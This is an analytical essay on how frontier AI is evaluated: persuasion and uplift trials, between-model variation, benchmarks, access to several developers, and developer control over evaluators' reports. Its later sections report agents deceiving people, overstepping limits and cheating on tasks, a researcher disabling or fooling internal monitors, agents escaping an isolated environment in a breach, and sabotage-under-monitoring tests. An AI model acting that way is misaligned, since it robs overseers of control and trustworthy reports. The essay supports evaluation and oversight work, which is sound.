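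Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested methods for calculating prediction intervals on simulated data with between 3 and 100 studies. The standard method did not reach its stated accuracy when there were few studies. Another method did so on average, even with three studies, but its individual intervals were often far too wide or too narrow. Mátrai and colleagues also caution that an estimate of zero variation between studies is probably too low. An evaluator who tests three models and sees similar results should therefore not conclude that all models are alike.

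The best direct evidence on variation between models comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, tested how well 19 models could change people's opinions on political issues. The outcome was a change of opinion rather than better performance at a task, but the study had enough participants to measure each model's effect separately and precisely.

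In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 percentage points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. The standard deviation of these effects is about 1.4 points, or 14% of their average, so any one of the four would have given a fair idea of the others. But the two versions of GPT-4o had the largest and smallest effects, so the product name was a poor guide to which models had similar effects.

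Model size did not reliably predict the effect either. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, persuasion rose by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power used for training. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The researchers also took a small open model with an effect of about 6 points and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the effect to about 9 points, roughly that of the older GPT-4o. People outside the original developer can therefore create much of the variation in persuasiveness.

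Nobody knows whether σ is similarly small for laboratory work or cyberattacks. It could be much larger when success depends on one difficult step that only some models can explain.

Researchers also choose models deliberately, whereas the formulas assume random, independent draws. The Active Site team took models from the developers whose models did best on biology tests, and Bean and colleagues wanted widely used models and one that drew on internet search. A selection of leading models probably understates the variation among all the models people can download.

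Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so an evaluator who tests several of them learns more about that developer's other models, but less about the rest of the market, than one who tests unrelated models. Suppose an evaluator tests four models from the same developer, and their effects have a correlation of 0.5. With σ and *s* as before, the error in the estimated average for all developers' models is 9.4 points, compared with 7.1 for four independent models. The error in predicting a fifth model is 12.2 points when all the models are independent. Here it is 9.4 if the fifth model comes from the same developer and 13.7 if it comes from another.

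If an evaluator tests every model that counts as current, the error of the current average no longer includes the σ²/M term, because no current model is left out. The evaluator still can't tell from the result what next month's model will do.

### One model, a pool, or a group for each

Researchers can give everyone in the AI group the same model, let them choose from a pool, or assign separate groups to different models. The table compares these designs for a trial with 400 participants, 200 of them in a control group without AI. In the last design, four groups of 50 each use a different model, and each is compared with the same control group. An effect counts as detectable if the trial has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level.

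| Design | What it estimates | Smallest detectable effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Uplift from that model | 14 points | Every other model, and the variation between models |
| Free-choice pool | Uplift from access to the pool | 14 points | Which models helped, and whether people chose well |
| Separate group for each of four models | Uplift from each model, and their average | 22 points for one model, 14 for the average | Benefits of combining models, and small differences between them |

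With separate groups, researchers could detect a difference between two models only if it were at least about 28 points. Correcting for testing four models would also raise the threshold for detecting each model's own effect from 22 to about 26 points. Without that correction, they would need 200 people for each model, and 1,000 in total, to bring that threshold back to 14 points.

Suppose only one of the four models helps, and it adds 20 points. A one-model trial will almost certainly detect this if it tests that model, but researchers who pick at random will choose one of the other models three times out of four. In a pool, if people divide evenly among the models and stay with their first choice, the average gain is only 5 points, and the trial has a 17% chance of detecting it. If everyone finds the helpful model and switches to it, that chance rises to about 98%. With separate groups,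 the trial has about a 72% chance of detecting the helpful model's effect, or 51% after the correction.

Letting participants choose from a pool of models is therefore a reasonable way to test how much the available models can help people, provided that participants have enough time to learn which ones are useful. A positive result shows that at least one model, or some combination, gives uplift. A null result is stronger evidence against uplift than a null result from a single model, but it may mean that participants chose badly. Assigning each model to a separate group is the best design for comparing models or estimating σ. When a decision concerns only one model, testing that model alone makes the best use of participants.

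The medical trial by Bean and colleagues had a separate group for each of its three models and a control group, and collected 600 answers from each. People using any of the three models were significantly less likely to name a relevant condition than people in the control group. Because the groups were separate, one especially confusing model can't explain the poor result, as it might have if the models had been pooled. Three hand-picked models are still too few to represent all models.

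*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) spread participants much more thinly. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either with one of 13 models or without AI. If 500 people were split equally among those 14 groups, each group would have fewer than 40. With all the models combined, people with access to AI clearly did better. They earned 81% more per minute, before bonuses, and their average grade was 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people without AI.

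Merali looked for a trend across the 13 models rather than a precise estimate of each model's effect. With a model one year newer, people finished tasks about 8% faster (p ≈ 0.04). With a model trained using ten times as much computation, they took about 6% less time, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). Merali's attribution of 56% of the progress to more computation and 44% to better methods depends on that imprecise estimate. The design worked well for measuring AI's overall benefit, but less well for explaining why some models helped more than others.

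### Findings with a date

A trial can also become outdated because models, users and the alternatives to AI all change. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues' revised account of their interviews, describes how this can happen even during a trial. One interviewee planned a cybersecurity experiment with public models that could run code and install software. Later, the same model began to refuse more often, and the team could not access the earlier version.

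If a developer updates the model for everyone at once during a trial, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a product that changed along the way. If participants have different versions at the same time, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep a fixed, labelled version available until the study ends. This would make the result easier to interpret, but would not stop it from going out of date.

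User skill changes too. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. Another interviewee pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model today, while a developer deciding on a release may need to know how well they will use it in a few years. A developer could therefore release a model after a trial correctly found no uplift, and uplift could still appear later even if the model stayed the same.

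The baseline is also a problem, because people without the new model can increasingly use older AI instead. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and the success rate with the best AI rises from 30% to 60% in yearly steps of 10 points. If evaluators compare the first AI with the internet alone and each later one with the previous year's, they will measure an uplift of 10 points every year, even though the gain over the internet alone reaches 40 points by the fourth trial. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by reporting each group's success rate as well as the difference and, where possible, including a group that uses no AI.

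These accounts come from interviews in July and August 2025 with people who mostly worked in the United States. They are good evidence that researchers face these problems, but not of how often the problems change a result.

In one of METR's experiments with software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, so the result covers whatever mix of tools they chose. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI features.

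The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with the projects and the projects' size both contributed to the slowdown, and thought that AI might save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

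The trial in METR (2025) established that the experienced programmers who took part were slower on their own projects when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR was concerned that readers would take this to mean that AI was not generally useful. It wrote that the result did not rule out a benefit from later models, or even from the same models with better tools.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR (2026)). Neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. The returning programmers' result does differ from the original one. A rough calculation that assumes the two studies were independent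 suggests that chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 2% of the time.

Better models are a plausible reason for the change, but the experiment had also changed. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers would not take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

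METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks were likely to be those that AI helped most. It calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the benefit had grown. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a firmer claim, that the new data suggests recent models speed programmers up materially. That direction is probably right, and participants' own accounts support it, but the first experiment showed how wrong such accounts can be.

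METR therefore could not update its old result by repeating the same trial. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. Programmers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect.

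### Regular trials with benchmarks in between

In his article for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site researchers, accepts that developers cannot run a long trial for every release. To keep the evidence current, he suggests running large trials about twice a year, perhaps more often later, and testing each new model with benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are still a good guide to what people can do with the models.

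Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model, the company can strengthen the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal does not work if the company cannot withdraw the model, the possible harm in those months is too great, or the next trial is too far away. It therefore offers little protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

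Publication has to be faster too. The Active Site paper appeared about eight months after the trial began. If trials started every six months and took that long to publish, the latest published result would always describe models from 8 to 14 months earlier. Evaluators could shorten the delay by sharing preliminary results with developers and governments. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appeared. It would also have to keep recruiting participants who don't use AI, because later participants might be more skilled than earlier ones.

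Benchmarks can carry a result from one model to the next only if models with higher scores reliably give people more uplift. If *r* is the correlation between benchmark score and uplift across models, the scores leave a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 − r²)

unexplained. With σ at 10 points, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 6 points and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 8.7. In the earlier example with four models, the error in predicting a new one would fall from 12.2 points to 8.4 or 10.9. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the evaluator knows the exact relationship between scores and uplift. A new model may also score higher than any in the trials, and the old relationship may not continue beyond the range in which researchers measured it.

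The evidence for such a relationship is poor. Bean and colleagues collected 236 questions from a medical benchmark on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right, and benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. When simulated users replaced the human participants, they did better than real people, and their results were only weakly correlated with those of real people. With only three models, though, the study provides better evidence about predicting which scenarios cause trouble than about predicting which models do.

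Merali tested more models and found a similar gap in the quality of people's work. On tasks that did not need outside tools, grades for the models' own work rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People using the models scored about 4.3, whichever model they had (p ≈ 0.85 for a trend). Newer models saved people more time, so whether a model's progress carried over to its users depended on the outcome measured. The tasks were short and the models had little access to tools, which may have limited what people could do with the best models.

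Righetti notes that models already outperformed experts on most biology benchmarks, yet the Active Site trial found no clear benefit on its main measure. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it also cannot show much further improvement, even if newer models help people more.

Righetti's trials could test whether the benchmarks work, but two pool trials a year would give evaluators only two uplift figures to compare with benchmark scores. Testing four models in separate groups in each trial would give eight, but would require more participants or produce less precise results. Evaluators could also keep one older model in each new trial. If people did better with that model than in the previous trial, while the control group's results had not changed, improved user skill would be a likely explanation.

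Until researchers have measured how benchmark scores relate to uplift, benchmarks are more useful for deciding when to recheck an old result than for predicting the size of uplift. If a minor update leaves the relevant scores, tools and refusals unchanged, an evaluator can reasonably keep relying on a recent trial. But if a new model does much better at a step where participants used to fail, such as designing the right DNA sequence, an earlier null result is no longer good evidence about that step. The evaluator could then run a short trial of that step alone, without waiting for the next full one.

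## Do evaluators need access to several developers' systems?

Whether an evaluator needs access to several developers' systems depends on the claim it wants to support. A firm about to buy a chatbot needs to know about that product and would learn little from tests of a rival's model. A government that wants to know whether AI companies have their internal systems under control can't find out from one company, however thoroughly an evaluator examines it.

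| Claim | Whose systems the evaluator needs | Is public access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This product gives attackers substantial help | One developer's | Yes, if the tests succeed. A failure usually calls for a version without safeguards |
| The most capable AI system can do this task | Whichever developer has that system | Only if the developer has released it |
| At least one AI company has this internal problem | One company's, if it has the problem | Rarely |
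| AI in general helps people do this task | Several developers' | Usually |
| No leading AI company has this internal problem | Every leading company's | No |
| Company A's models are safer than company B's | Both companies', with equally good test set-ups | For released products |

To support a claim about AI in general, evaluators need access to several developers' models because the effect can vary from model to model. A claim about the most capable system concerns only one developer's model, but evaluators first have to know which developer has it. Published scores rank only released models, and any of the leading companies may have a stronger one that it hasn't released. To show that no AI system can do a task yet, evaluators need access to the strongest internal model at every company that might be ahead.

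### Public and privileged access

Evaluators can easily test several developers' public models, because they don't need a special agreement with any developer. In METR's November 2026 study of abilities relevant to AI research, Kinniment and colleagues present evidence from evaluations of public models.

Privileged access is harder to get because each developer has to grant it separately. It includes access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and information about how a company uses AI internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks twelve as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

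Public models can also be a poor guide to the models companies have internally, as thezvi concludes from METR's later study of Anthropic. An evaluator could test many companies' public models and still miss the most capable model in existence.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained privileged access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission.

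Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR published a single public report in May. Because METR assessed companies rather than particular models, it can repeat the exercise at regular intervals without waiting for a product launch.

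METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

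The evidence on motive came mostly from incidents that METR found in public documents, heard about privately from the companies, or saw in its own tests. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming,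 so METR inferred that current models would find such an attack very hard.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face breach in July fits that forecast. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days.

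The depth of METR's evidence varied across the four companies. Only Anthropic hosted an embedded researcher, under an arrangement that one of its staff had started separately from the pilot. METR learned about the monitors at the other three mainly from information those companies supplied.

### The terms of the pilot

METR called the pilot an excellent step forward but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

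The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It removed some supporting details without a note. METR says none of these were important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

Any company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. This could bias a conclusion about the whole industry, because a company has more reason to leave if its private report is bad. Suppose that ten companies start and four have a serious problem with their monitoring. Two of those four leave, and everyone else stays. The evaluator then reports on eight companies, of which two have the problem, so the rate appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. More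 generally, if a fraction *q* of companies have the problem and a fraction *e* of those leave, then

apparent rate = *q*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *qe*).

If every company with the problem withdraws from the evaluation, the apparent rate of the problem is zero. When the published report doesn't mention withdrawals, readers who see four companies named cannot tell whether a fifth started.

METR concluded that agents at the participating companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which would still be true if a company with worse results had left. It also concluded that the agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. This second claim is more sensitive to which companies take part because it sets an upper limit on the danger, and a single missing company with poor defences could make it wrong for the industry as a whole.

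Companies that never joined cause the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, none of which was in METR's pilot. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades cover safety in general rather than rogue deployments. A company with weak safety practices may also have less capable agents, which would make a robust rogue deployment harder. Absence from the pilot doesn't prove that a company refuses outside scrutiny either, since xAI has given METR access and free usage for other work. Still, the four companies that were willing to take part probably behave better than the industry as a whole.

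Developers' option to leave can affect a report even if none of them uses it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer silent exit and which redactions it contested. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but together they could make the public report milder than the evidence warrants.

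METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It could make a statement about all four without ranking them, and a ranking would have been hard to defend because METR knew one company's monitoring much better than the others'. But without a ranking, a regulator can't tell from the report which company most needs to improve, and a company with poor monitoring is under less pressure to fix it.

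### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Both used a public API, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. The tests mostly measured what the models tend to do rather than what they can do, but the problems of comparison apply to both kinds of test.

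*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's researchers judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up answers.

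Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran many of its tests with software it had built for Claude, which handled requests to use tools as plain text instead of through the dedicated mechanism in OpenAI's API. Almost certainly for that reason, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools.

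Another test measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well each model worked in their set-up, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns. A poor set-up can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has trouble using its tools will also have trouble carrying out sabotage.

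OpenAI's tests had a different bias. For one test, people had searched for conversations that led OpenAI's models to break their instructions, and the company then replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did very well, even better than o3. But nobody had searched in the same way for conversations that led Claude to break its instructions, so the test probably made Claude look better than it was.

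The exercise still produced useful evidence. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was as good as its own or better, which commercial bias would not explain. Each company also had experienced testers and let the other use methods that most outsiders lacked at the time.

Competitors who test each other are still not independent evaluators. Each company chose its own tests and had a commercial interest in both sets of results. Each might gain by finding fault with its rival, or might hold back because the rival was about to publish findings about it. They exchanged results before publication to make major misunderstandings less likely, which also gave each a chance to object. Both benefit if the public believes leading models are safe. None of this proves that either company softened its findings, but an evaluator with no competing product would not raise the same doubts.

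Such exercises are also unlikely to cover unreleased models, since a company would have to show a rival its next product. Bowman and colleagues expect the exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and often require experience with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the tests for others to use would work better on a large scale. OpenAI wanted more standardised test software and considered independent bodies, such as the British and American government institutes, particularly valuable in this area. Interest in mutual testing continues, though. In *AI #189*, thezvi mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from SFF, a philanthropic fund, for helping AI companies inspect each other.

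### The case against requiring several developers

An evaluator that examines more companies has less time for each. If it has twelve staff-weeks, it can spend them all at one company or three at each of four. METR's researcher spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring alone. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, so more money might not help quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The same arrangement at four companies would take 24 people.

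A detailed review of one company can answer questions that a broad survey might miss. METR used extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A survey of four companies would probably not have examined one company's threshold so closely.

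Comparisons can also mislead when evaluators are better at testing one developer's models than another's. Suppose two models each succeed at half of a set of tasks, but unfamiliar software ruins 6% of the second model's runs, lowering its score to 47%. Chance could easily explain this gap after 1,000 runs of each model, but after 5,000 runs of each it would be statistically significant. The extra runs would not reduce the error, and the evaluator would confidently report a difference that does not exist.

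Developers also worry about their secrets leaking. An evaluator who knows how one company trains its models might reveal something to a competitor even by asking a question that suggests a certain method works. Someone who broke into the evaluator's systems could steal several companies' secrets at once.

Finally, an evaluator that wants to keep every company participating must offer terms that the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose each of four companies has a 70% chance of accepting strict terms, independently of the others. The chance that all four accept is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If softer terms raise each company's chance to 90%, the chance that all four accept rises to 66%. METR's offer of silent exit is consistent with this reasoning, but it is unknown whether any of the four would have refused stricter terms.

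### Which replies hold up?

A common protocol would have every company answer the same questions and provide the same kinds of access. This would make the companies' information easier to compare, and a company that wanted an exception would have to ask for one. Work on shared rules has begun. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions staff contributions to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

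But a common protocol does not solve the elicitation problem if it only means using the same software for every model. Anthropic did roughly that, and it put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would give each model the same amount of expert effort and let its developer check the set-up for errors before scoring begins. The evaluator could report two scores for each model, one with shared software and one with the software its developer recommends. If two models swap places between the scores, the evaluator should not claim that either is better.

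Using separate teams for each developer is a good way to protect companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Under such a system, the people who study one company need not see another's information. Someone still has to combine the findings, but that person can often work from summaries that describe a weakness without explaining the company's training methods. However, separate teams need more staff, which worsens the shortage of evaluators.

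Anonymising the results is a weaker solution. It may persuade a hesitant company to take part, and evaluators can still make claims about all four participants or about at least one of them. However, readers cannot use the results to compare the companies or decide which product to avoid. With only four participants, readers may also be able to guess which company a passage describes.

Several evaluators could instead each study one company in depth and pool their findings. Together they would cover several companies, and no single organisation would have to hold every company's secrets. This requires enough qualified evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR, so the work need not all fall on one organisation.

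If each company has a different evaluator, though, a difference in results may come from the evaluators rather than the companies. They can check this by first running the same tasks on the same public model. Suppose evaluator A gets a score of 60% from that model and evaluator B gets 52%. A then gets 70% from one company's unreleased model, and B gets 64% from another's. The first company's model seems to be ahead by 6 points, but A's methods also drew 8 points more out of the public model. The adjusted difference is

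(70 − 60) − (64 − 52) = −2 points,

which puts the second company's model slightly ahead. The adjustment assumes that A's advantage is the same for every model, so a result this close should count as a tie. It also costs little, because neither evaluator needs anyone's permission to use the public model.

Pooling works best if the evaluators publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that people have tried private sharing between AI companies and found it very difficult for social and legal reasons. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. In her experience, companies learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish, and publication also lets outside scientists judge both the companies and the evaluators.

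Even with pooling and a common protocol, removing the bias caused by companies withdrawing unannounced would require evaluators to name the participants before the work began and report any that left. A company could still keep its reasons and data private, but readers would know that its results were missing.

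## What happens when the developer sets the terms?

A company that can withdraw from an evaluation without announcing it decides whether readers see its results. Developers usually also choose who evaluates them, which models and staff the evaluators see, how long the work lasts, whether to pay for it, and what the evaluators may publish. Any of these choices can mislead readers, even if every sentence in the published report is true.

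### How a true report can mislead

Suppose one organisation finds serious problems 80% of the time and another finds them 40% of the time. Either can truthfully write that it tested a model and found no serious problem, but the statement means much less coming from the second. A developer may choose the second without trying to hide anything, perhaps because it prefers people it has worked with before. Sometimes the developer also approves individual evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes one such agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but outsiders can't check whether the screening also keeps out tough critics.

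The choice of models matters in the same way. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it is allowed to publish results only on released models. If the released models did well and the internal one did badly, the public report could describe the good results accurately and leave out the bad ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full version, so some people with authority over the company would know about the bad results.

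A developer can also choose which employees the evaluators interview. If 10 of the 200 people in a department know about an unreported incident and would mention it if asked, an evaluator who picks 20 people at random has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. If the developer picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero, and the evaluator can then truthfully report that nobody it interviewed knew of an incident.

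The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much time can matter. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, their report could have been accurate about every transcript they had seen and still wrong about the incident. Even with six days, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes.

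A developer can control publication through a veto, a right to remove passages, or a right to comment on a draft. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text. The approved text still reported the model's high rate of cheating. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. A change of emphasis can affect what a hurried reader remembers even if every sentence is accurate.

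### Money and future access

Payment can influence which questions an evaluator asks and how gently it words the answers. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage. Transluce and its staff are not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and a temporary workspace.

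Evaluators with other sources of income can risk displeasing a developer. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But its greatest need is access to unreleased models, and it still depends on developers for that. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

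METR and Redwood gave unusually direct evidence of this pressure. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Their reason was public-spirited, since a harsh report that ended all such investigations could leave everyone knowing less. Still, readers should allow for the influence of concerns about future access, even though nobody paid for a favourable result.

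### How much is silence worth?

A simple calculation shows how much these restrictions can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. An outside evaluator would find such a problem 80% of the time and never reports one that does not exist. If the evaluator can publish freely and no adverse report appears, there are two possibilities. Either the company has no problem (70%), or it has one that the evaluator missed (30% × 20% = 6%). The chance of a problem has therefore fallen to

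6 / (70 + 6) ≈ 8%.

Now suppose that the developer can block half of all adverse reports. This adds a third possibility, that the evaluator found a problem and the developer blocked the report (30% × 80% × 50% = 12%). The chance of a problem when no adverse report appears is now

(6 + 12) / (70 + 6 + 12) ≈ 20%.

Readers who don't know about the blocking will believe the answer is 8%.

The same method works for the other restrictions. Let π be the chance of a problem before the evaluation, *s* the chance that the problem lies within the agreed scope, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds it if it does, and *c* the chance that the developer lets the finding out. Then

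chance of a problem after silence = π(1 − *sdc*) / (1 − π*sdc*).

| Problem within scope (*s*) | Evaluator finds it (*d*) | Finding gets out (*c*) | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 28% |

In this example, blocking half the adverse reports misleads readers exactly as much as halving the scope or hiring an evaluator who is half as likely to find the problem. If the developer does all three, there is still a 28% chance of a problem when no adverse report is published, so readers learn almost nothing from not seeing a report.

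Some evaluators have negotiated the right to say publicly that a developer withheld something. Suppose the developer still suppresses half the adverse findings, and also removes trade secrets from one in ten of the other reports. In either case, the evaluator adds a note that something is missing, without revealing what. If a report has no adverse finding and no note, the chance of a problem is back to 8%. If it has a note, the chance is 64%, so the developer has gained little by hiding the finding.

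A note disclosing redactions is much less useful if the developer removes something from nearly every report. If nine reports out of ten had harmless redactions, a note would mean only a 22% chance of a problem. The right to disclose redactions therefore works best when the developer may redact only a few kinds of information.

Evaluators have published adverse findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its May 2026 review, METR wrote that a survey Anthropic cited about its staff's use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. A developer's involvement therefore does not stop all criticism, but outsiders can't tell what share of adverse findings is published because they don't know how many there were.

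### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

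Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The account of the talks relies on unnamed sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

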